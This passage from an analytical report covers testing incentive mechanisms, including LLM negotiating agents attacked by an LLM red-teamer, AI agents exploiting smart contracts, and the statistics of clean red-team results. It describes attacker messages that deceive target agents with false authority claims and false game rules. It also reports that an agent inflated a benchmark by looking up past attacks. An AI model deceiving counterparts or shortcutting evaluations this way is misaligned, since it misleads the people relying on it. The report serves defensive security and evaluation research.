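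The models doing the searching were also limited. Four smaller open models, trained in the same way, reached between 46 and 52 percent on the real regulations, and Liu and colleagues tested no closed frontier models. The models wrote each plan as a single piece of text, so they could not try something, see what happened and change course, as an AI agent with tools could. The measured recall is therefore a poor guide to what a strong user would find.

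The study did not test formal verification, human review of the rules or monitoring after launch, so its negative results on defences do not apply to them.

### Tax law as computer code

Formal verification needs rules that a computer can execute. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) translated a selection of tax and company laws into code and searched for profitable ways to structure a multinational company. The simulated company could open subsidiaries, license a patent between them or transfer the patent's ownership. It earned the same fixed revenue in each of four countries however it was organised, so any large difference in profit after tax had to come from the structure.

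The search expanded 1,000 states at each step, mixing promising plans with ordinary ones. Ranked by profit, the complete plans fell into distinct groups separated by sharp drops in profit. The most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law that covered dealings with low-tax jurisdictions such as Bermuda. These provisions were part of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used for about two decades to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

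When laws are written as code, a computer can in principle check every plan up to a given length, as it can check every bid in a small auction. This search found a loophole, but it only sampled plans, so it certified nothing. A complete check would still cover only the encoded laws and the three permitted actions.

Translating the law into code is the hardest part. At some settings, the language models that Fratrič and colleagues tried never produced a correct translation. Lawyers may also disagree about what a provision means, so the prototype treats tax law as a set of possible calculations with different degrees of legal support. A proof about the code would hold for one reading of the law, and a well-advised taxpayer could argue for another.

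### Opponents that search for profit alone

Economic games avoid the problem of an unreliable judge because a formula determines each player's profit. The messages that misled rival bidders in a first-price auction came from one such experiment, which Wang and colleagues call profit-driven red teaming. Their other three games help separate weaknesses in the agents from weaknesses in the rules.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played the attacker throughout. In each of five rounds, the search generated three variants of each set of instructions it had kept, tested every variant in several games, and kept the four that earned the most. This produced about 60 variants at most. Wang and colleagues then compared the best attacker with the original over 20 games each.

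In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 units, and each must cover a cost of 30. They share a profit of 40 if they reach a deal and get nothing otherwise. The target's instructions stayed fixed during the search. Afterwards, the researchers "hardened" the target by having it draw lessons from its worst games and adding them to its instructions.

| Target | Attacker's profit before search | Attacker's profit after search | Target's profit after search | Target's profit once hardened |
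|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the attacker earned about what an even split would give it. An attacker that bargains hard against a sensible opponent might push this towards 40, which the rules allow. It can earn more than 40 only if the target accepts a loss. GPT-OSS-120B's decision to accept 5 of the 100 units shows a weakness of the agent, because it lost 25 after its cost and could have refused and lost nothing.

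GPT-5.2 lost about 20 in each game where it reached a deal with the attacker. It looks safer because the attacker's average profit stayed just below 40, but the two players' profits add up to 26 rather than 40, which means they reached a deal in only 13 of the 20 games. The attacker's average is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 25 to 53. Wang and colleagues label this as the interval for the increase in profit, but it is centred on 39.10, the profit after the search.

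The players in the other two games also have a combined profit of 40 to share. In one, a seller with a cost of 40 trades with a buyer who values the item at 80. In the other, two players who each value a project at 70 must raise 100 between them to fund it. The attacker averaged a profit of more than 40 against five of the six targets in the trading game and two of the six in the project game. In the worst case, the target paid the full 100 for a project worth 70 to it.

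Many of the attacker's messages read like ordinary negotiation, with appeals to deadlines, claims of official authority or false descriptions of how the game counted profit. A filter that looks for known attacks on language models could easily miss them.

A designer can guard against some of these mistakes by changing the rules, for example by rejecting any deal below a player's stated cost or by removing free-text messages. Both restrictions also remove options that honest players may want. The first-price auction is harder to classify. If two bidders agree to keep their bids low, the seller bears the loss, but the experiment does not score the seller. A tester who looks only at the bidders' profits could mistake a weakness of the auction for a weakness of one bidder.

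After hardening, all six targets went from an average loss in the bargaining game to an average profit, but each still earned less than half of what an even split would have given it. The test used the same attacker that had produced the lessons. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that hardened agents also do well against newly trained attackers in most cases, but that a minority need further rounds of attack and repair.

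## Financial contracts on blockchains, their audits and their bounties

People have to interpret regulations, which makes it hard to tell real loopholes from false ones. Smart contracts largely avoid this problem. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds its users' money and pays it out according to its code, so a strategy works if the code pays out. The code is public, and anyone can test a strategy on a private copy of the blockchain before using it. A successful exploit pays at once, and usually nobody can reverse it. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the assets in such contracts at more than $100 billion. The contracts' owners often hire auditors before launch and offer bounties for years afterwards, so later losses show flaws that those searches missed.

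### Prices and rounding rules that users can influence

Many exchange contracts hold a pool of two tokens and set the price by how much of each is left. One common formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, a small purchase costs about $1 per token. If a trader pays in another $1,000, the pool must keep 500 tokens, because 500 × 2,000 equals 1,000 × 1,000. The trader receives the other 500 at an average of $2 each, and the next small purchase costs about $4 per token. The trader has cheated nobody by moving the price this way.

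Another contract that relies on that price can be vulnerable. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* explains that lending contracts may value a borrower's collateral from the current contents of an exchange pool. (DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services that run on smart contracts.) A borrower who can move the pool's price may be able to borrow more than the collateral is worth. Moving the price in a large pool takes a lot of money, but a flash loan supplies it to anyone who repays within the same transaction. A tester who treats the price as fixed will overlook the borrower's ability to control it.

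Rounding matters because contracts calculate in whole numbers of a very small unit. For ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, this unit is the wei, a billionth of a billionth of an ether. Suppose a user owes 10.9 units. If the contract rounds down, the user pays 10 and saves 8 percent. A user who owes 10 billion units and a fraction also saves less than one unit, but that is a negligible share of the debt. The usual rule is to round in the contract's favour, but in a long calculation it can be hard to tell which direction that is. Users may also be able to trade until the amounts are small enough for rounding to matter.

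### Ten audits and a rounding error

Balancer runs exchange pools on several blockchains. On 3 November 2025, attackers used a rounding error to drain its Composable Stable Pools, which hold tokens that should trade at nearly fixed rates. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total loss at over $125 million, including losses at projects that copied Balancer's code, and reports that about $45 million was recovered.

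Balancer's *Security* lists ten audits by four firms between March 2021 and October 2022. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, trace the flaw to a change made in July 2021. Programmers repeated the change that September in the type of pool that suffered most of the attacks. The flaw therefore remained in the code for more than four years. OpenZeppelin and two other firms, Trail of Bits and Certora, later explained how their audits related to the flaw.

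| Audit | Firm | What it covered | Why it did not stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | The central contract and the first pools | The flaw did not exist yet |
| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | The same | The flaw did not exist yet, though the audit found similar rounding errors |
| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to an older type of pool | The audit did not cover the new pools |
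| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Two new types of pool | The audit reported the rounding problem but left its severity undetermined |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable Stable Pools | The audit did not cover the pools' mathematical code |
| September 2022 | Certora | Composable Stable Pools | The proofs concerned other properties |

According to a comment in the original code, the rounding was harmless only as long as nobody changed how the pools scaled their amounts. The new pools scaled them differently, which broke the assumption under which the first auditors had cleared the code.

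The October 2021 audit came closest. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that the auditors could not tell whether the rounding was exploitable in the pools as Balancer had configured them. They recommended extensive fuzz testing, in which a program tries large numbers of varied inputs. But a fuzz test might have reported an error of one wei, which would have been a correct lower bound on exploitability but of no practical use. Trail of Bits points out that such an error looks insignificant until someone finds the pool and settings that make it profitable.

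Auditors also had less reason to worry about rounding in 2021, when the largest thefts came from stolen keys, faulty access controls and compromised websites. Rounding exploits became more common in 2023, when one emptied the lending project Hundred Finance. A similar exploit hit Sonne Finance in 2024. Trail of Bits responded by tightening its standards, and now rates code without a comprehensive rounding strategy as "Weak". It had rated Balancer's code "Moderate". Pools already in use still relied on their earlier audits, and attackers learned from each new theft.

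The audits included formal verification. In 2022 Certora used a prover, software that checks a property for every possible input, to show that users' shares in the pools never add up to more than the total number of shares and that nobody can create new shares without adding assets. Both properties can hold while a trader takes out more than they put in. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) acknowledges that simplifying the pools' arithmetic made the proofs easier but can hide small rounding errors that accumulate.

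Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the flaw. Swapping one token for another and back should never leave a user with more than they started with, and no operation should reduce the value of a share. The first property amounts to an upper bound of zero on the gain from one family of strategies, whereas Certora's earlier proofs did not bound any user's gain.

Balancer simplified its next version, partly by removing pools that included their own shares among their tokens, which is a form of conservative restriction. The new version did not have the flaw, but its central contract is still too complex for a complete proof. Certora checked the rule about swapping back and forth on a simplified pool, used tests where the prover failed, and acknowledges that the rule does not exclude every exploit.

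A proof about code also does not cover the people and systems around that code. Runtime Verification, a firm that sells formal modelling, makes this point about Kelp DAO, a project that lost $292 million after passing an audit. Every such project relies on assumptions about who controls the signing keys and how outside infrastructure behaves, and nobody can test these assumptions until someone writes them down.

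Monitoring detected the attack on Balancer quickly, but the operators had few ways to respond. Certora noticed the attack within half an hour and identified the cause in less than three hours. SecurityWeek reports that Balancer could no longer pause the pools mainly affected because their pause period had ended. The Berachain blockchain halted its entire network to protect its users, according to The Record. Trail of Bits recommends rate limits and similar controls, which reduce the loss from an unforeseen exploit.

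One loss does not show how often audited contracts fail. Brener and colleagues report that OpenZeppelin's audits have caught more than 700 critical or high-severity flaws before launch. They blame the practice of buying audits as separate reviews of particular pieces of code, and recommend continuous review by a firm that knows the whole system. OpenZeppelin sells audits, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the gaps between the Balancer audits support it.

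### What an unclaimed prize shows

Balancer also offered a bounty. The Block's *Balancer Labs is offering white hat hackers $2 million* (2021) reported a top prize of 1,000 ether for critical flaws, which was then a record. The bounty evidently did not lead to a warning that prevented the attack.

Stuart Schechter and Rainer Böhme, who study the economics of computer security, have argued that a bounty can work as a price. Anyone who could find an exploit for less than the prize would profit by reporting it, so an unclaimed prize suggests that finding one would cost the available searchers more than the prize. An owner could raise the prize over time to learn more about that cost.

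The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has objected to cracking contests, in which a company challenges the public to break its product. If nobody wins, the reason may be that nobody competent tried. This is a serious problem for the price argument, because searchers must decide whether to spend their time before they know that an exploit exists. Let $\pi$ be the probability that there is one, $f$ the chance that a particular searcher would then find it, and $r$ the chance of being the first to report it. With a prize of $B$ and a search cost of $c$, the search is worthwhile only if

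$$\pi f r B > c.$$

Suppose the prize is $2 million, and a searcher puts these probabilities at 1 percent, 10 percent and 50 percent. The search is then worth $1,000 on average, so an expert who would need a week will probably do something else. The unclaimed prize shows only that searchers with these expectations thought a search would cost more than $1,000. Audits reduce this problem by paying testers for their time even if they find nothing.

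Typical payments can be far below the top prize, as another project's record shows. Lido's *Bug Bounty Program with Immunefi* has run since May 2021 and offers up to $2 million. By August 2026 it had paid just over $395,000 for 43 reports, an average of about $9,200 each. Payments could be this low because Lido's contracts have no critical flaws or because too few experts have looked for them.

The terms of a bounty can also set a low reward for a serious flaw. The Block gave minor rounding errors as an example of the less significant flaws in Balancer, whose lowest bounty was 5 ether, then about $10,000. Anyone who noticed the rounding problem would have had to work out how to profit from it before they could expect the top bounty.

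At that point, the searcher could take the money. The attack brought in more than $100 million, while the 1,000-ether prize was worth a few million at most. Someone who cared only about money would have chosen the prize only if, after allowing for the risk of punishment, they expected to keep no more than a few percent of what they stole. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for ordinary software. A bounty pays for disclosure and enough evidence to fix the problem, whereas the buyer of an attack pays for exclusive access and secrecy. The size of a bounty is therefore a poor measure of what an exploit is worth to an attacker.

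Balancer's current bounty terms narrow the gap only for smaller flaws. In July 2026 Immunefi, which has hosted the bounty since 2022, listed a prize of 10 percent of the funds at risk, with a minimum of $100,000 and a maximum of $1 million, so the prize stops growing once more than $10 million is at risk.

The same percentage and limit applied to people who rescued money during the attack, under an agreement Balancer had already adopted. In *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, Xeonus and 0xDanko count about $3.9 million that outsiders saved this way. One anonymous rescuer returned almost $2.7 million for a reward of about $268,000. Others returned about $49,000 but gave up their reward by not completing the identity checks. Some skilled searchers are evidently honest enough to accept much less than they could have kept, so an owner does not have to match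 the value of an exploit to attract reports.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang that supports this view. Honest searchers and attackers race to find the same flaws, and each searcher's cost rises with the square of their effort. A higher prize for severe flaws makes honest searchers more likely to find them first and attackers less likely to do so. But the model assumes that the owner fixes a flaw after the first attack, and a fix helps less when a single attack can empty a contract.

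A sudden fall in search costs changes what an unclaimed bounty shows. If an AI agent reduces the cost of an attempt to $2, a $2 million prize makes an attempt worthwhile even if its chance of success is a few in a million. If many people then search and nobody claims the prize, that is much better evidence of security than an unclaimed prize was when a search took an expert a week. But the lack of claims before costs fell no longer indicates what a search costs now.

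Costs do seem to be falling. The Ethereum Foundation, which offers bounties of up to $1 million, warns that replies may take up to a week because AI submissions have increased. Google has changed its rewards for flaws in Android and Chrome, which *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* interprets as a response to a change in the supply and quality of reports.

### AI agents against real contracts

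In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues worked with Anthropic to build SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. An agent receives a contract's code, a private copy of the blockchain from before the attack, and up to an hour to write a program that makes a profit. Ten models, with eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

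Because the models might have read about many of these attacks in training, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million, although two contracts accounted for 92 percent of that. The result implies that a search by the AI agents of late 2025 would have found many flaws that had gone undetected until a human attacker found them.

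The amount taken also depended on the model. In one case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same flaw, because Opus looked for every place where the flaw applied. A tester who used only GPT-5 would have found the flaw but underestimated the possible loss by about two thirds.

Xiao and colleagues also ran two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, which left a profit of $218. At half the cost, the profit would have been $1,956. Contracts that are barely worth attacking can therefore become attractive targets if running the models becomes cheaper. A real attacker exploited one of the flaws four days after the agents found it. Many of these contracts held little money and had probably undergone little testing, so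 the two finds do not indicate how many flaws remain in large, audited contracts.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the benchmark with 12 attacks reported after the start of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. The other models tested all failed to exploit the same contract in eight attempts, so a tester who relied on them would have judged that contract safe.

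The amount that Anthropic's best models could take had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That rate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 contracts, a few of which are probably worth far more than the rest. Still, an owner who tests a contract once with the best available model may have only a few months before a better model appears.

The results depend heavily on the funds, data and tools that the agents receive. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) collected 22 attacks that took place after the release of every model it tested. The best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws, but no agent produced a working exploit in any of the 110 agent-incident pairs. Mythos Preview was a stronger model, but that probably doesn't fully explain why it did better, since weaker models also took millions in the study by Cheng and colleagues. SCONE-bench originally gave agents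 a large balance to trade with, market data and a tool for finding the best trades. The agents in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* had to obtain the information and tokens they needed themselves. An owner who saw only the *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* result might have concluded that AI agents posed little threat, two months before Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 contracts.

Peng and colleagues had set out to check EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm. It contains 117 serious flaws that human auditors had found, mostly in public competitions. On the exploitation task, which uses only a selected subset of these flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Agents were worse at finding flaws. The best score in the original version was 45.6 percent, according to the security company Cantina,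 partly because some agents stopped after finding one problem. An owner who replaced human auditors with one of these agents would therefore have missed many flaws that people had found. The benchmark does not measure how many flaws agents would find that people missed, because its graders cannot reliably check them.

These scores come with two further cautions. OpenZeppelin (2026) notes that most of the audits were public before the models' training ended, and judged at least four of the supposed flaws impossible to exploit. Peng and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed with the task and the supporting software.

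The a16z crypto test shows how easily a benchmark can overstate what an agent can do. It ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 past cases of price manipulation. In the first run the agent succeeded in 10 cases, but it had looked up the real attacks through a service meant to supply the contracts' code. After the researchers cut off that access, it succeeded in 2. With structured guidance on how such attacks work, it succeeded in 14, or 70 percent. The researchers had distilled that guidance from the same 20 cases, so the last result is little evidence of how the agent would do on new contracts. It does suggest that publishing the details of past attacks can make a weak searcher dangerous.

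In every failed case, the agent had correctly identified the flaw but either could not work out a complete attack or wrongly concluded that one would be unprofitable. When the researchers lowered the profit required for success from $10,000 to $100, the agent persisted for longer and succeeded more often. Similarly, the auditors who reported Balancer's rounding problem in 2021 had found the flaw but could not tell what it was worth. Problems that earlier testers dismissed as unprofitable may therefore be a good place for a better searcher to start, and owners could have newer agents re-examine them first.

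Finding an exploit also seems easier than repairing the contract. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 541 past attacks on nine blockchains and tested agents on three tasks. The best scores were 37.5 percent for detecting flaws, 43.7 percent for exploiting them and 23.4 percent for writing a patch that blocked the attack without breaking legitimate transactions. Codex with GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million from 200 cases at a cost of $2.39 each, or less than $500 in total. Some of this success may again come from memory. But owners who use the same agents as their attackers should expect to find more exploits than the agents can block. For Balancer's older pools, even a perfect patch would have protected only users who moved their money, because nobody can change a pool's code after its launch.

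## When the users of a mechanism search better than its testers

Ten audits did not prevent the theft from Balancer, but an audited contract is presumably still safer than one that nobody has examined. A clean result, meaning a search that finds no exploit, puts no upper bound on exploitability, but it can lower the probability that an exploit exists. The size of that reduction depends on how likely the testers were to find an exploit if there was one.

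### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose testers make $n$ independent attempts, each with a chance $p$ of success, and all of them fail. The chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that $p$ is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful response, the rate of harmful responses to such prompts is probably below 0.57 percent, or one in 174.

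For an incentive mechanism, $p$ is the testers' success rate, which can be completely different from the users' rate. In the decision market with thirty options, a tester who submits a million random reports that all fail can rightly be confident that $p$ is below three in a million, but a forecaster who works out the exploit succeeds every time.

Kaur argues that finding no exploits under one distribution of strategies puts no limit on how often exploits succeed under another, unless someone can justify an assumption that links the two. If every exploit lies in a set of strategies that testers almost never try and users almost always do, the tests will probably find nothing and nearly every user will exploit the mechanism. Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another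 as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. With a mechanism, the two distributions are likely to diverge after launch even if they start out alike, because users repeat and copy strategies that work.

The rule of three also leaves open how likely it is that the mechanism has a serious exploit. To work that out, a designer multiplies the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result if there is a serious exploit divided by the chance of one if there isn't. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign reports an exploit when a serious one exists, and $q_0$ the probability that it reports one when none does. The likelihood ratio for $n$ clean and independent campaigns is

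$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}.$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, one clean campaign divides the odds of a serious exploit by nine. Each halving of the odds counts as one bit of evidence, so the campaign provides 3.17 bits. Kaur chose these values of $q_1$ and $q_0$ as an illustration and did not measure them. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence if each prompt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a bad model and a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing an acceptable one.

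The false alarm rate matters as much as the success rate. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.85, five clean campaigns provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than a single campaign did before. A team that reports every harmless rounding error in a smart contract might have rates like these. Red teams often publish only their success rate, but without $q_0$ nobody can tell how much evidence their clean results provide.

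In these calculations a campaign counts as one trial, however many probes it contains. An expert who makes a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial, because all hundred depend on the same person's ideas. If it never occurs to the expert that a bidder could bribe a rival, all hundred probes will miss that exploit. A second trial needs a different operator or random seed and must carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse this method in their own favour by counting probes as trials. Fixed lists of prompts have a milder form of the problem. If testers write 25 variants of each idea, and results for variants of the same idea have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

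A designer also has to measure $q_1$, because it is unclear how much evidence a clean result provides when the testers' skill is unknown. Kaur recommends using a positive control, a system known to have the fault. For a mechanism, this could mean planting exploits and counting how many the testers find, similar to how SocioHack measured recall on loopholes that regulators had already closed. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable controls but almost never report the resulting detection rate.

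### Exploits beyond every tester

Suppose a mechanism has a 50 percent chance of containing an exploit, and each campaign has a 90 percent chance of finding the exploit if one exists. The testers check everything they report, so there are no false alarms ($q_0 = 0$). One clean campaign lowers the probability of an exploit to 9.1 percent, a second lowers it to 1.0 percent, and a third to 0.1 percent.

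Suppose that half of the exploits the mechanism might have are beyond every tester. Before testing, there is a 50 percent chance of no exploit, a 25 percent chance of one that the testers can find, and a 25 percent chance of one that they can't. Repeated test campaigns that find nothing all but rule out an exploit that the testers can find, but the mechanism is still twice as likely to have no exploit as to have one that they can't find. The probability of an exploit can't fall below one third, however many campaigns find nothing.

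More generally, let $b$ be the share of possible exploits that no tester can find. Starting from even odds, the odds of an exploit after $n$ clean campaigns are

$$b + (1-b)\,0.1^{\,n},$$

which never fall below $b$.

| Share of possible exploits beyond every tester | Probability of an exploit after one clean campaign | After two | After three | Lowest it can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
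| 1% | 9.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 16.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 33.6% | 33.4% | 33.3% |

When half of the exploits are out of reach, the second and third campaigns are almost a waste of money, and a designer could easily fail to notice. In a fair trial that included exploits both within and out of reach, each campaign would find 45 percent of them. If the designer then treated ten clean campaigns as ten independent trials at that rate, they would calculate the probability of an exploit as 0.25 percent when it was still one third. New operators and random seeds do not solve this, because the same exploits are out of reach for all of them.

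The designer may not even see the 45 percent. Someone has to think of an exploit before planting it, so planted exploits will mostly be ones that testers can find. The trial might then show a success rate close to 90 percent and give no sign of the exploits that testers can't find.

Whether to launch also depends on the stakes. Kaur derives the standard rule that if launching with a serious fault would be $L$ times as bad as a needless delay, the designer should launch only when the odds of a fault are at most $1/L$. In the example with half of the exploits out of reach, the odds never fall below one half, so testing can justify a launch only if an exploit would be at most twice as bad as a needless delay. If it would be a hundred times as bad, no amount of testing is enough unless $b$ is below 1 percent.

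An exploit that neither testers nor users can find does no harm for now. The exploits that matter are those users can find, and $b$ is the share of these that the testers would miss however long they searched. If the testers can find everything that any user can, $b$ is zero, and three campaigns that find no exploits are as reassuring as they look. But $b$ can rise after launch. When users get a better AI model, they can find exploits that no one could find before, and the earlier test results are no evidence about those exploits.

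### Estimating what a search has missed

Testers can estimate part of what they have missed from the pattern of what they have found. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species in a rainforest, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzz testing.

The simplest is the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose a search has tried $n$ inputs, and let $f_1$ be the number of different behaviours that exactly one input has produced. The chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is then roughly

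$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If the $n$ inputs were shuffled, each would be equally likely to come last. The last input would be a discovery only if no other input had produced the same behaviour. That is true of $f_1$ of the inputs, so the last one has an $f_1/n$ chance of being a discovery, and the next input tested has about the same chance.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and had reached 447 paths through the program's code exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been reached exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million. AFL had not crashed the program. Because a first crash would count as a new path, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the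 next input causes a crash.

A related formula estimates the total number of behaviours from how many were seen once and how many were seen twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, and the formula estimated a total of about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the earlier one was about 18 percent too high.

The same method could work for exploits. If a hundred independent campaigns produce 200 reports of working exploits, and ten of those exploits appear in only one report each, the next report has about a 5 percent chance of describing a new exploit. That estimate would help a designer decide whether to pay for another campaign.

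But the estimate describes only the search that produced it. Böhme notes that all the statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. The estimated total is the number of paths that the same fuzzer would find if it ran forever. In the earlier example, these methods could show that the testers had nearly exhausted the exploits within their reach, while the probability of an exploit remained at one third. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines the residual risk in tested software as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug. This definition does not cover a user's next strategy, which may come from a very different search.

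The estimate can be far too optimistic even as a forecast of the same search. AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and changes it further, so its chance of hitting a particular error grows as the campaign goes on. The standard estimators assume that this chance stays constant. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that these estimators substantially underestimate the risk for searches that adapt. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the permitted risk. Böhme and Liyanage propose estimators that correct for the bias. An AI agent that learns from its failed attempts probably creates a similar bias, perhaps a larger one.

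### The rising cost of discovery

Testers might be reassured by how quickly the computing power needed to find each new flaw grows. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of computing time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that a fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but that each additional flaw found in the same time may require doubling the number of machines again.

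This happens because a few flaws are easy to find and many are very hard. If each flaw is half as likely to turn up as the one before it, doubling the number of inputs reveals roughly one more flaw. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment with the same pattern, in which code coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million machines, and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker with a hundred times Google's 2.5 million machines would find at most about five more. For an attacker with twice Google's 2.5 million, they put the chance of finding one at 15 percent or less. That seems too low on their own reasoning, because five flaws for a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling. They should get 15 percent only if the hundredfold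 increase had found one flaw. On either estimate, the attacker would need enormous resources to get far ahead.

The exact amount of computing power needed is open to dispute. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that the speed of well-coordinated fuzzers grows by a larger factor than the number of machines, which may weaken the rule.

A more important limitation is that Böhme and Falk assume an attacker who runs the same fuzzer as the owner. Such an attacker can try more inputs, but each input has the same chance of exposing a flaw as one of the owner's. A better searcher has a higher chance with each input, and may easily find a flaw that the owner's fuzzer would take centuries to hit. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the difference with two parameters, one for how fast a search begins and one for how much harder each flaw is to find than the last. In the model, more creative searches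 find more flaws even if they are slower.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that after $t$ hours a fast search is finding $10/t$ flaws an hour and a creative one is finding $1/\sqrt{t}$. Counting from the end of the first hour, the fast search has found 69 flaws by hour 1,000 and the creative search has found 61. By hour 10,000, the totals are 92 and 198. An owner who watched only the fast search would see its rate of discovery fall and might conclude that few flaws were left.

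Something like this seems to have happened with FFmpeg, a video library that most browsers and streaming services use. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in it. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. A test that runs a faulty line exposes the flaw only if the input makes the line fail. The rule of three would put the tools' success rate below six in ten million per run. That bound may well be correct, but it would have been no protection against an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These are the developer's own claims, and they do not show what share of all flaws the older tools were missing.

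### Advantages on the testers' side

Testers can make up for weaker search by making more attempts, as long as each attempt has a realistic chance of finding the exploit. Suppose each independent attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time for a tester and 10 percent of the time for a user. A tester who makes 500 attempts before launch has only a 0.7 percent chance of missing the exploit. The user's tenfold advantage would matter much more if the tester's chance per attempt were one in a billion.

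Testers can usually make many attempts, because a failed one does them little harm. A bidder whose lie fails in a real auction loses money and may attract attention. Testers also go first, so the owner can fix what they find before anyone has money at stake. And they can use the mechanism's internals, as gradient searches of neural auction networks did, whereas a bidder in a live auction might see only who won and at what price.

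Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators tools that attackers lack, such as AI models without safety training or models trained to look for the specific danger being tested. This advantage lasts only as long as nobody steals or publishes the models. They expect evaluators can outperform amateurs but might not match a state with its own specialists, whose abilities are hard to plan for because they are secret.

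An incentive mechanism can keep less secret than most systems, because users have to understand how it pays them before it can reward honesty. Smart contracts can keep almost nothing secret, so their users have the same access as the testers and can practise attacks just as easily. Users can also keep searching for flaws long after an audit ends, as the theft from Balancer showed.

The testers also have the harder task, because a user needs only one exploit and the testers need to find them all. If a mechanism has ten exploits and the testers have an independent 90 percent chance of finding each, they find all ten only 35 percent of the time. The owner can repeat the search after each round of fixes, which helps with exploits the testers are able to find.

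### AI systems as testers

If a mechanism's users will be strong AI agents, the natural response is to test it with agents at least as strong. A developer can do this with a new model before anyone else has it. PiunikaWeb describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview defensively with partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft while it was still unreleased. For a mechanism owner with that kind of access, $b$ may be close to zero for a while.

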